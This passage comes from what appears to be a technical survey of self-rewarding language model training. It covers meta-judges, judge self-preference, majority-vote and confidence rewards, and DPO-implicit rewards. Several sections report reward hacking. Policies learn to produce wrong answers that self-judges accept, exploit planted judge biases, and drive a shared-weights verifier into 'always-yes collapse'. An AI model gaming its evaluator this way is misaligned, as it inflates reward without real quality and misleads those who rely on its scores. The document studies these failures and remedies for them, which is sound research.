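The round-by-round results support the meta-judge less strongly than the final scores do. Only rounds 1 and 2 trained the judge. By the end of round 3, the meta-judge's advantage had shrunk to about half a point, and most of the final gap opened in round 4, when both versions trained only on answers. The length setting ρ also differed in that round, at 0.4 with the meta-judge and 0.1 without it. Raising ρ to 0.3 for the version without the meta-judge brought its score only to 35.8%, so the setting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the experiment can't separate its effect from the meta-judge's. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, with a margin of error of about two points on each.

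The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 63.2% after training on the grading examples to 66.6% in round 2, then fell to 63.0% by round 4.

The meta-judge's own biases grew quickly. It preferred the judgment with the higher score in 63% of comparisons before the first round and in 98% after it. Its preference for the judgment in first position also rose, from 44% to 68% over all comparisons and from 48% to 88% when the two judgments gave the same score.

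A meta-judge biased toward high scores creates a feedback loop. It selects generous judgments for training, the model learns to score generously, and the same weights then act as the next meta-judge. After two rounds of judge training, the average score had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell a good answer from a very good one. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists this saturation and the persistent position bias among the method's main limitations. A fourth role that judged the meta-judge would have the same problem, because it would also run on the weights being trained.

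### Two opinions in one model

A model trained with DPO can compare answers in two ways, through its written verdicts and through the DPO-implicit reward. If both measured quality, they should usually rank the same answer higher.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested this on Mistral-7B, a small open model. They repeated the procedure of Yuan and colleagues and found that the two signals disagreed on about half of all pairs in every round, as often as they would by chance. One reason was that the model was a poor judge. Its written verdicts on pairs from a labelled benchmark were right only about 50% of the time, and those of its instruction-tuned version about 60%, counting only pairs in which the judge gave the two answers different scores.

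The same experiment shows how much answer length can inflate a self-rewarded model's win rate. Over three rounds, the instruction-tuned model's ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for answer length, rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%.

To fix this, the researchers train the two signals to agree. When one signal ranks a pair of answers with high confidence, a penalty pulls the other towards the same ranking, and DPO uses only pairs on which both signals rank the same answer higher. To reduce position bias, the researchers average the written verdict over two prompt templates and both orders of the answers. With this method, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. A similar starting model reached 15.9% when trained on the verdicts of a strong outside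 reward model.

Two signals from the same weights can agree and still be wrong if they share a bias. On labelled pairs, however, the cases where both signals agreed were more accurate than either signal alone. The result can't show that consistency caused all of the gain, because the new method also changed the judge from scoring single answers to comparing two, used several prompts, and penalised length. Removing the consistency training from the last round lowered the final score only to 22.7%, although the model entering that round had already had two rounds of it.

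### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers more highly than others would. It is hard to measure because a strong model may deserve the high marks it gives itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a paper on medical questions, separates bias from quality by comparing ranks given to the same answer. It subtracts the rank a model gives its own answer from the average rank that outside judges give it. If the outside judges give an answer an average rank of 3.5 and the model that wrote it gives it a rank of 2, the bias is +1.5.

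Work from 2026 generally finds self-preference, but not in every model. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that compares twelve judges with human labels, finds it in most pairs where the judge and the writer are related models. It also finds that most judges prefer longer answers more strongly than people do. In tests of child safety, *CAREBench* (2026) finds that judges are modestly more lenient towards models from their own family, even after allowing for how strict each judge is and how good each model's answers are. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than other judges were.

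These studies compare answers from different models. In the self-reward loop, every candidate comes from the same policy, so a uniform preference for its own work makes no difference. If the judge adds half a point to every answer, the ranking stays the same, and GRPO removes the extra half point when it subtracts the group average.

A bias affects training when it favours some of the model's answers over others. If a judge prefers long answers, or phrases typical of its own style, the policy can earn more reward by producing more of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with deliberately planted biases. When the judge favoured certain words or answers that praised themselves, the policy learned to exploit the bias on both datasets tested. The biased reward kept rising while an unbiased version stalled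 or fell. No reward hacking appeared in two other settings, and the researchers suggest that the favoured behaviour was too rare there for the policy to discover.

Uniformly generous grading becomes harmful when it pushes scores to the top of the scale, because answers of different quality then get the same score. It also matters when the reward depends on a fixed pass mark, as it does when a judge only marks answers right or wrong.

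### Mathematics, one step at a time

Written scores work poorly for mathematics. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to evaluate long solutions in two ways. Its agreement with people was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for the next step.

They therefore applied self-reward to individual steps. At each step of a solution, the policy writes six candidates for the next step and compares them with one another. A candidate's score is the number of other candidates it beats. The highest-scoring candidate becomes part of the solution and forms a DPO pair with the lowest-scoring one. If all six tie, the search goes back one step.

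Three rounds of this raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 51.3% to 55.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for a 72-billion-parameter model. Grading whole solutions raised the smaller model's accuracy from 51.9% to 53.1% but lowered the larger model's from 57.1% to 55.8%.

These averages weight all six tests equally, although two are competitions with only 30 and 40 problems. The larger model answered eight more problems correctly on these two, which accounts for about four-fifths of its average gain. Its accuracy on MATH, a much bigger test, rose by one point. The smaller model's gain of nearly four points on MATH is firmer evidence.

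Most of the improvement again came from outside supervision. Training on worked solutions raised the smaller model's score from 36.1% to 51.3% before any self-reward. The grading examples depended on OpenAI's o1 model and on a reward model trained on PRM800K, a large set of labels for individual reasoning steps. After training on this seed data, the smaller model judged steps correctly in 92.8% of test cases. After three rounds of self-reward, its answers had improved, but its judging accuracy was about the same, at 92.2%.

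### Right or wrong

When a question has a definite answer, the judge can mark each solution as correct or incorrect. Suppose it accepts a correct answer with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*. If an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected answer earns 0, the average reward is *t* for correct answers and *f* for wrong ones, so training favours correct answers by *t* − *f*. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones still gives a strong signal, but one that accepts every answer gives no signal because *t* and *f* are equal.

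In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tested such verdicts on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, both solved the puzzles and judged the solutions. The judge saw only the final expression, so the solver's explanations couldn't influence the verdict. Under three of four grading prompts, the solver still found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its true performance suffered. Under the fourth and most explicit prompt, training went almost the same way as when a program checked the answers, and performance improved by about 20% in both cases.

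On simple integration problems, the rate of each type of error was about 10%, and the model kept improving. The researchers then had it write its own practice problems. Its score on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a university contest, rose eight points to 43%. They point out that this beat GPT-4o's 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so a one-point difference means little.

The judge in these experiments was always a frozen copy of the Qwen model from before training, so it did not change as the policy learned. Simonds and colleagues think the judge's fixed ability probably caused the eventual plateau, and they propose updating the judge. Their Countdown results also show that a policy can learn to fool a judge even when it is frozen, as happened with three versions of the judge.

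He and colleagues had the model check its own answers during training and used its verdicts as the reward. They trained two small Qwen3 base models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, with a separate program used only to measure how often the verdicts were right. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking. Their accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of correct solutions rose throughout. Performance ended well above that of a model trained on its own confidence.

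The recovery, which He and colleagues read as a sign that self-verification resists reward hacking, is ambiguous on its own. A verifier that accepts every answer is right exactly as often as the policy is, so its accuracy rises whenever the policy improves. The steady rise in correct solutions is better evidence, because a verifier that accepted every answer could not have produced it.

The result also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The smaller base model learned with one verification prompt but failed with another. Its instruction-tuned counterpart learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

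### When mistakes become more convincing

Countdown is an unusually favourable case because the answer contains everything needed to check it. But to check that a word problem's answer is 42, a judge usually has to solve the problem again. Otherwise, it can only assess whether 42 looks plausible.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Chenyu Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers, and learned from the accepted and rejected ones through DPO. The required answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

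The rate *t* stayed near 0.96 while *f* rose from 0.65 to 0.91, so the advantage of being correct shrank from 0.31 to 0.06. Training also changed the judge's weights, so the judge might have become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou froze the original judge and had it grade the new answers. The frozen judge also accepted more of the wrong ones, so the mistakes had become more convincing. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families accepted more of them as well, and a panel that required three families to agree still passed 55%.

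These numbers come from a deliberately weakened model. When the model could reason step by step, about 84% of its answers were correct from the start, and the judge's pass rate exceeded the true accuracy by only 9 percentage points. This gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so it is small when a model is usually right. But label-free methods matter most on problems that a model usually gets wrong, where the gap can be large.

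A self-judge can also become more lenient during training. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) breaks each request into a checklist and rewards the fraction of items that an answer satisfies. If a user asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", an answer that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3. With a separate model as verifier, this method raised scores on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, by up to 11.1 points. When the model being trained checked its own answers without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps even though its reward rose, which the researchers call "always-yes collapse". Because the verifier and the writer share weights, training can raise the reward by making the verifier say yes more often, which is easier than writing better answers.

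A little outside information does much to prevent this. Dash and colleagues keep training the verifier on labelled examples and penalise any general rise in its acceptance rate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that rewarded itself for "Yes" verdicts eventually learned to get them for wrong solutions. Giving the judge the true answers for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse.

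Zhou's remedy needs no labels. The judge must commit to its own answer before using the candidate answer, and it accepts the candidate only if the two match. This cut the acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. Instructing the judge to recompute the solution had not helped, apparently because the candidate answer it could see influenced its calculation.

But the judge in that test could solve about 93% of the problems that the handicapped policy got wrong. A model judging itself at full strength has no such advantage. If it must solve a problem before it can recognise a correct answer, it loses what made Countdown work, the ability to recognise correct solutions it would rarely have found. Its reward then depends on whether two of its own attempts agree, so an error it makes consistently will pass.

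## How can agreement among answers, or confidence in them, serve as a reward?

Agreement among a model's own attempts can be the entire reward, with no judging step. Other methods score a single answer by how confident the model was while writing it. Both rewards are easy to set up, and in 2025 researchers reported that each worked nearly as well as training on gold labels in mathematics.

### Counting votes

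Voting began as a way to answer questions, not to train models. Researchers sample several solutions to a problem and keep the most common final answer, which is right more often than a single solution because mistakes tend to differ from one another. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use the same vote as a training signal. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning or TTRL, trains a model on the very questions that will test it, without showing it the answers. For each question, the policy writes *N* solutions, and a program extracts the final answer *a*(*y*) from each one. The most common answer, *â*, becomes the pseudo-label, and only rollouts that match it earn a reward of 1:

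$$r(y_i)=\mathbf{1}\big[a(y_i)=\hat a\big],\qquad \hat a=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[a(y_j)=a\big]$$

"Majority" voting is strictly speaking plurality voting, because the winning answer needs more votes than any other answer but not more than half of all votes.

Suppose eight rollouts give the answer 12 four times, 15 three times and 9 once, and the right answer is 15. GRPO then produces these advantages:

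| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| 15 | 3 | −1.00 | +1.29 |
| 9 | 1 | −1.00 | −0.77 |

Rewarding agreement with the vote changes the probability of seven of the eight rollouts in the wrong direction. The wrong answer, 12, becomes more likely, and the right answer, 15, becomes less likely. Only the single rollout that answered 9, which is also wrong, is correctly made less likely. If 12 had been right, the vote and the gold label would have produced the same update.

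A wrong vote gives fewer wrong rewards when the answers are scattered. Suppose that in eight rollouts the correct answer, 15, appears once, 12 appears twice and five other wrong answers appear once each. The vote picks 12, but the five rollouts with other wrong answers correctly get nothing. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the vote was initially right on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those from gold labels. However, the model solved only about one problem in six, so giving every answer a zero would have matched about 83% of the rewards and taught the model nothing. When the vote is wrong, the rollouts that gave the winning answer still get a positive advantage.

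The vote also depends partly on luck. Suppose a model gives one answer 50% of the time and another 35%. The second answer gets more votes than the first about a quarter of the time in a group of eight rollouts, and about a twelfth of the time in a group of 64. TTRL uses 64 rollouts for the vote (32 on the larger MATH-500 test) and trains on only 16 of them to save computing power. A bigger sample identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, but that answer may still be wrong.

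### What TTRL gained

Zuo and colleagues trained three models separately on each of three sets of competition problems. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from MATH. The table gives accuracy before and after training, with one answer per problem.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.0% → 20.0% | 32.5% → 53.0% | 33.0% → 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7% → 43.3% | 38.6% → 67.5% | 50.6% → 84.2% |
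| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.3% → 3.3% | 19.3% → 32.5% | 47.8% → 61.8% |

For comparison, the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that its developers trained on 3.1 million labelled examples scored 83.6% on MATH-500. Unlike the TTRL model, it had not been trained on the test questions, and Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can seem unfair. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same questions with the correct answers, and TTRL's accuracy stayed close to that run's. Training with TTRL on one set of problems also improved scores on the other sets, so the model did more than memorise its answers to the test questions.

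The AIME result attracted the most attention, but the increase from 16.7% to 43.3% amounts to thirteen problems solved out of 30 instead of five. Zuo and colleagues first described it as a gain of 159%, while the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *TTRL* gave the AIME gain as 211%. With so few problems and such a low starting score, percentage gains vary a lot with the details of the evaluation.

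Another measurement is harder to explain as a model only learning to repeat its most common answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) highlights Qwen2.5-Math-7B's maj@64 on MATH-500, the share of problems on which the most common of 64 answers is correct. TTRL raised it from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training had only taught the model to give its existing majority answer every time, its accuracy with a single answer would have risen to 66.4% and its maj@64 would have stayed there. Some majority answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right, which is possible because every question updates the same weights, so training on one question can change the answers to others.

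But some of the gain probably had little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 32.5% of the second-hardest, and its answers to the easiest averaged 2,339 tokens. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems in an average of 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably failing at something other than mathematics, such as stopping when it has finished or putting the answer where the program looks for it. On the hardest level, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%. Qwen's pretraining data may also have contained some of these problems.

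Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that TTRL permanently lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on 54% of MATH-500 problems, while the model's overall score held steady or rose slightly.

### Softer votes

A five-to-three vote and an eight-to-nothing vote produce the same kind of label, although the second is much better evidence. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding everything about the answers except which one won. In experiments for *RESTRAIN* (2025), the winning answer's chance of being correct fell almost linearly as its number of votes fell. RESTRAIN therefore weights pseudo-labels by their support and penalises answers on questions where the model shows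 little confidence.

Another solution is to give every answer partial credit. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, present EMPO, which sorts a group of *G* rollouts into clusters with the same meaning. Each rollout's reward is the share of the group in its cluster:

$$r(y_i)=\frac{|C(y_i)|}{G}$$

In the example above, EMPO gives rewards of 0.5 for 12, 0.375 for 15 and 0.125 for 9, which become GRPO advantages of +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. The right answer, 15, is penalized much less than under the plain vote, but an answer that appears only once is penalized more. EMPO therefore discourages correct solutions that the model rarely finds more than the plain vote does.

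Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other. EMPO can check this with simple text-matching rules for mathematics, and with a small separate language model for ordinary prose. Using this model means the method relies on some outside help, although the model isn't used to judge which answer is right.

EMPO also skips questions on which the model is too sure or too unsure. It measures this with semantic entropy, where *p_c* is the share of rollouts in cluster *c*:

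$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c$$

*H* is 0 when all eight answers match, 2.08 when all eight differ, and 0.97 for the example group. The upper threshold removes questions whose largest cluster means little, and the lower one prevents the model from becoming more and more certain of answers it already gives consistently.

Unlike TTRL, EMPO tested models on different questions from those used in training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five mathematics tests rose from 30.7% to 48.1% after training on 20,000 mathematics questions without answers. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many fields, rose from 32.1% to 50.1% after training on 18,000 questions from physics, economics and other subjects.

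The MMLU-Pro gain may be mostly due to prompting. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same untrained model scored 49.7% on MMLU-Pro with the exam's original prompt format. EMPO may therefore have taught the model to do without a better prompt what it could already do with one.

A model's answers can also agree for a superficial reason, such as the model misreading an ambiguous phrase the same way each time. Co-Reward tries to catch this by rewording the question. In the formula that He and colleagues give for it, an answer earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to the reworded one. If the majority answer is 12 for both wordings, 12 earns two points. If it is 12 for the original and 15 for the reworded question, each earns one point, and the update no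 longer favours either over the other. Rewording still can't expose a false belief that the model holds however the question is phrased.

None of these changes helps much when the right answer has far fewer votes than the leading one. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority, and a softer vote still favours the largest group. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses a more cautious method, which accepts a winning answer as correct only when the consensus is strong and otherwise learns mainly from answers it can label as wrong.

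### When a model also writes the problems

Majority voting doesn't require known answers, so a model can write the questions too. In R-Zero, a proposer writes problems and a solver learns from majority votes on them. The proposer earns the most reward for problems on which the solver is about 50% confident, and a penalty discourages it from repeating similar problems.

If *p* is the winning answer's share of the votes, the function 1 − 2|*p* − ½| has this shape. A problem on which all eight rollouts agree gets a reward of 0, because the solver has nothing to learn from it. One with eight different answers gets 0.25, and the example problem, where 12 has half the votes, gets the maximum of 1.

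That problem is just hard enough to be useful, but its pseudo-label is wrong. R-Zero steers the proposer towards problems at the edge of the solver's ability, where there is most to learn, but RESTRAIN's results suggest that a majority answer is much less reliable when only half of the answers agree than when all of them do. A better solver doesn't fix this, since the proposer will move on to harder questions that split the solver's answers again. *Absolute Zero* (2025) avoids this conflict by using only coding tasks, which a program can check.

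Other systems reward the proposer differently or not at all. SeRL filters the proposed problems with fixed rules and doesn't train the proposer. CPMobius rewards its proposer, called a coach, based on changes in the solver's performance. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and the solver.

### Confidence in each token

A language model is confident about the next token when it assigns nearly all the probability to a few tokens. Several methods use this confidence as the reward, assuming that models tend to be more confident when they are right.

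Zhao and colleagues use self-certainty, the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution *U*, in which every token is equally likely, and the model's own next-token distribution. For an answer of |*y*| tokens and a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens, it is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)=-\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{j\in V}\log\big(|V|\,\pi(j\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

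where *y*_{<*t*} is the part of the answer before token *t*.

If a vocabulary has only four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the self-certainty at that point is −¼ [log(4 × 0.7) + 3 log(4 × 0.1)], or about 0.43. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give about 0.05, and a uniform distribution gives 0.

Two other methods, EM-RL and RENT, reward low token-level entropy:

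$$r(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{j}p_j\log p_j$$

A third measure, from a method called RLSF, is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, which RLSF averages over the final answer only. All three measures reward peaked distributions, but they can disagree about which distribution is the most confident:

| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy (lower is more confident) | Gap between the top two |
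|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 0.9, 0.033, 0.033, 0.033 | 1.19 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 0.498, 0.498, 0.002, 0.002 | 2.07 | 0.72 | 0 |

In the last row, the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, yet this distribution has the highest self-certainty. Entropy weights each token by its probability, so unlikely tokens contribute little to it. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so it rises sharply when the model gives some of them almost no probability. A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and few of them make sense at any given point. Self-certainty therefore depends largely on how little probability the model gives to implausible tokens, and much less on how it divides probability among the plausible ones.

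Zhao and colleagues prefer self-certainty because earlier work found it less biased towards long answers and better at picking good answers from a set. In their comparison on Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty and entropy led to similar peak accuracy, but accuracy then held steady with self-certainty and declined with entropy. When they used the entropy reward on the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model soon began repeating a single character, which earns a high reward because it is so predictable.

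### Confidence in a whole answer

Self-certainty and entropy measure the distribution from which the model chooses a token, regardless of the token it actually chooses. The sequence log-probability measures the choices themselves:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is their product, 0.36, and its log-probability is −1.02. EM-RL also has a version that uses the log-probability divided by the answer's length, and a method called RLSC uses the raw probability.

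Answer length distorts both scores. Adding a fourth token with a probability of 0.9 lowers the answer's probability from 0.36 to 0.32, even if the answer needs that token to be correct. It also raises the average log-probability from −0.34 to −0.28, even if the token is only padding. When Zhao and colleagues tested both kinds of score in separate experiments, the plain log-probability made the model's answers ever shorter and the average made them ever longer. Accuracy suffered in both cases.

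Raw probability is closely related to voting. Averaged over a model's own answers, it is the chance that two independent rollouts match word for word, while EMPO's average reward estimates the chance that they have the same meaning. Voting methods can therefore combine the many solutions that end in 12, while raw probability treats each wording as a separate answer. This matters a great deal for long solutions, because an answer of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 10⁻²³ even if the model would reach the same result nearly every time.

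### What Intuitor gained

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, replaces the usual reward in GRPO with self-certainty, so training makes the model's most confident rollouts more likely. The policy update treats the score as a fixed number for each rollout. When the researchers instead adjusted the weights directly to increase self-certainty, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (ICLR 2026) compares self-certainty, gold labels and majority votes as rewards, using the same training settings for all three. In its main experiment, Qwen2.5-3B made one pass through 7,500 MATH problems, with seven rollouts per problem. The trained models were tested on mathematics with GSM8K and MATH-500, on writing programs with LiveCodeBench, and on predicting a program's output with CRUXEval-O.

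| Reward for Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Gold labels | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, voting nearly matched gold labels, and self-certainty was slightly behind. Self-certainty's gains came almost at once. After ten of about 58 updates, the model scored 61.8% on MATH-500, slightly higher than at the end of training. The model trained with gold labels scored 59.6% after ten updates and kept improving.

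The improvement in programming was the most surprising result, since the model had trained only on mathematics, but it was also the least stable. The self-certainty model scored 9.0% on LiveCodeBench with a much weaker KL penalty and 8.1% with none, no better than before training. Its LiveCodeBench advantage over training with gold labels also did not carry over to larger models. At 7 billion parameters, the score was 19.0% with self-certainty and 20.0% with gold labels, and at 14 billion it was 30.0% and 29.6%. The advantage on CRUXEval-O did persist, at about four points for both sizes.

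Another Intuitor run trained Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems, without tests to check the programs. The resulting model scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, the same as the model trained on mathematics, which suggests that the reward reinforced general habits rather than programming knowledge. Zhao and colleagues examined the answers to ten programming questions and found that the model first learned to write valid code, and later to reason before writing it.

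Training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's MATH-500 score from 9.0% to 53.0% with self-certainty as the reward, and to 56.0% with gold labels. Before training, the model had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of the gain came from learning to respond properly. The reward can't create this ability from nothing, though, as Llama3.2-3B-Base started near zero on the same task and did not improve.

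Other models also improved, but by less. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy in mathematics rose from 43.6% to 47.6% with self-certainty, 47.2% with voting and 49.4% with gold labels. On OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, it rose from 30.2% to 37.2% with self-certainty and 37.4% with gold labels.

Self-certainty may be most useful as preparation for training on gold labels. Qwen2.5-3B scored 67.2% on MATH-500 after one pass with self-certainty followed by one with gold labels, compared with 64.4% after two passes with gold labels. Averaging the advantages from self-certainty and gold labels gave 63.2%.

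### What each signal needs

Voting needs final answers that a program can compare, which essays and proofs often lack. EMPO extends voting to short prose answers by grouping them by meaning. Voting also needs many rollouts per question, because it works by comparing answers with each other.

Unlike a vote, confidence can be computed for any text, including a poem or a legal argument, from probabilities the model already produces. It also continues to provide a training signal when the model has nothing left to learn. If all eight rollouts agree, a vote gives them the same reward and GRPO makes no update. Their confidence scores will still differ slightly, and GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so even tiny differences become full-sized advantages.

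A vote tests an answer in a way that confidence does not, though neither checks it against the facts. If eight solutions take different routes to the same number, a mistake in one of them would probably have changed its result. By contrast, a model that has often read that Sydney is the capital of Australia may write this with great confidence, and a confidence reward will make it more likely to write it again. Zhao and colleagues found that correct answers to MATH-500 had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones, especially after training with Intuitor, but this evidence comes from familiar kinds of mathematics problems, where the models had learned a great deal beforehand.

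Agreement and confidence are less closely linked to correctness on unfamiliar material. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds that both rewards fail on science questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both also made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct worse at MATH even as the rewards rose, whereas Zhao and colleagues had seen the same model improve with either reward. Their run was a single pass with well-suited settings, and they warn that Intuitor can be more sensitive to such settings because the model is not guaranteed to favor correct answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, tripling the learning rate turned a steady gain into a decline.

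## Can a self-reward be learned from data or read from a model's internal states?

Votes and confidence scores reward whatever a model already tends to write. A developer who has some labels can instead use them to build information about quality into the score. DPO does this as a side effect, because the change it makes to a model's probabilities defines a reward function. Other methods read a score from the model's logits or hidden states, or train the model to express one through the probability of a single token.

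### The reward inside a DPO-trained model

DPO rests on the formula for the optimal policy, solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. After DPO, the trained policy approximates π\*, so the first term, called the DPO-implicit reward, can score answers that nobody has labelled.

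Suppose β is 0.1 and a prompt has two candidate answers:

| | Log-probability, trained policy | Log-probability, reference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | −40 | −46 | 0.6 |
| Answer B | −38 | −39 | 0.1 |

The trained policy gives B about seven times the probability of A, so a log-probability reward would be higher for B. The implicit reward is 0.5 higher for A, because preference training raised A's probability more than B's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference means a 62% chance that the original labellers would prefer A.

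In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a training loop, DICE, on this score. They started with two open models already tuned with DPO on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs. In each round, the policy writes 16 answers per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a new DPO pair. The score compares the current policy with its predecessor, so both models in the ratio change every round. To keep the policy from forgetting its earlier training, DICE mixes the new pairs with original UltraFeedback pairs.

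The implicit reward also inherits a bias toward longer answers. In the first round, the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. DICE therefore subtracts a fixed penalty for each character and searches for the penalty that brings this average gap closest to zero. With the penalty it found, the preferred answers were on average 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones.

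For Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, one round of training gave these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training signal | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7% | |
| The model's written verdicts | 15.4% | |
| Implicit reward alone | 13.3% | 2,570 characters |
| With length penalty | 18.9% | 2,109 characters |
| With length penalty and half original pairs | 19.0% | 1,848 characters |

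The implicit reward alone did worse than written verdicts. Most of DICE's gain came from the length penalty. A second round raised Zephyr to 20.7%, and two rounds raised a Llama 3 model from 18.2% to 27.6%.

A test on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers gives better evidence for the signal itself. The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's preferences on 69.8% of the pairs, while a separate reward model trained on the same data matched them on 62.4%. GPT-4 supplied the labels for UltraFeedback, which Chen and colleagues describe as human preference data, so related models may have set the standard in both training and testing.

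Later rounds of such a loop add less than they seem to. If we ignore the length penalty and the original pairs, and each round reaches its exact optimum with the same β, training multiplies each answer's probability by the ratio that defined its reward. The next round's reward then ranks the answers exactly as before, so the loop extends the original preference training without learning any new preference. In the example, A becomes about 20 times as probable as B after one round, and the next round favors A again. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds, and they warn that a poorly trained implicit reward can make the process collapse.

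### Credit for each step

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward also splits into one number per token. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, use these numbers to assign credit within a solution. (Pan and colleagues cite this work under the name Fei.) Their method, SPRO, adds up the log-ratios from the start of a rollout to token *t*:

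$$\tilde R_t=\beta\sum_{j=0}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

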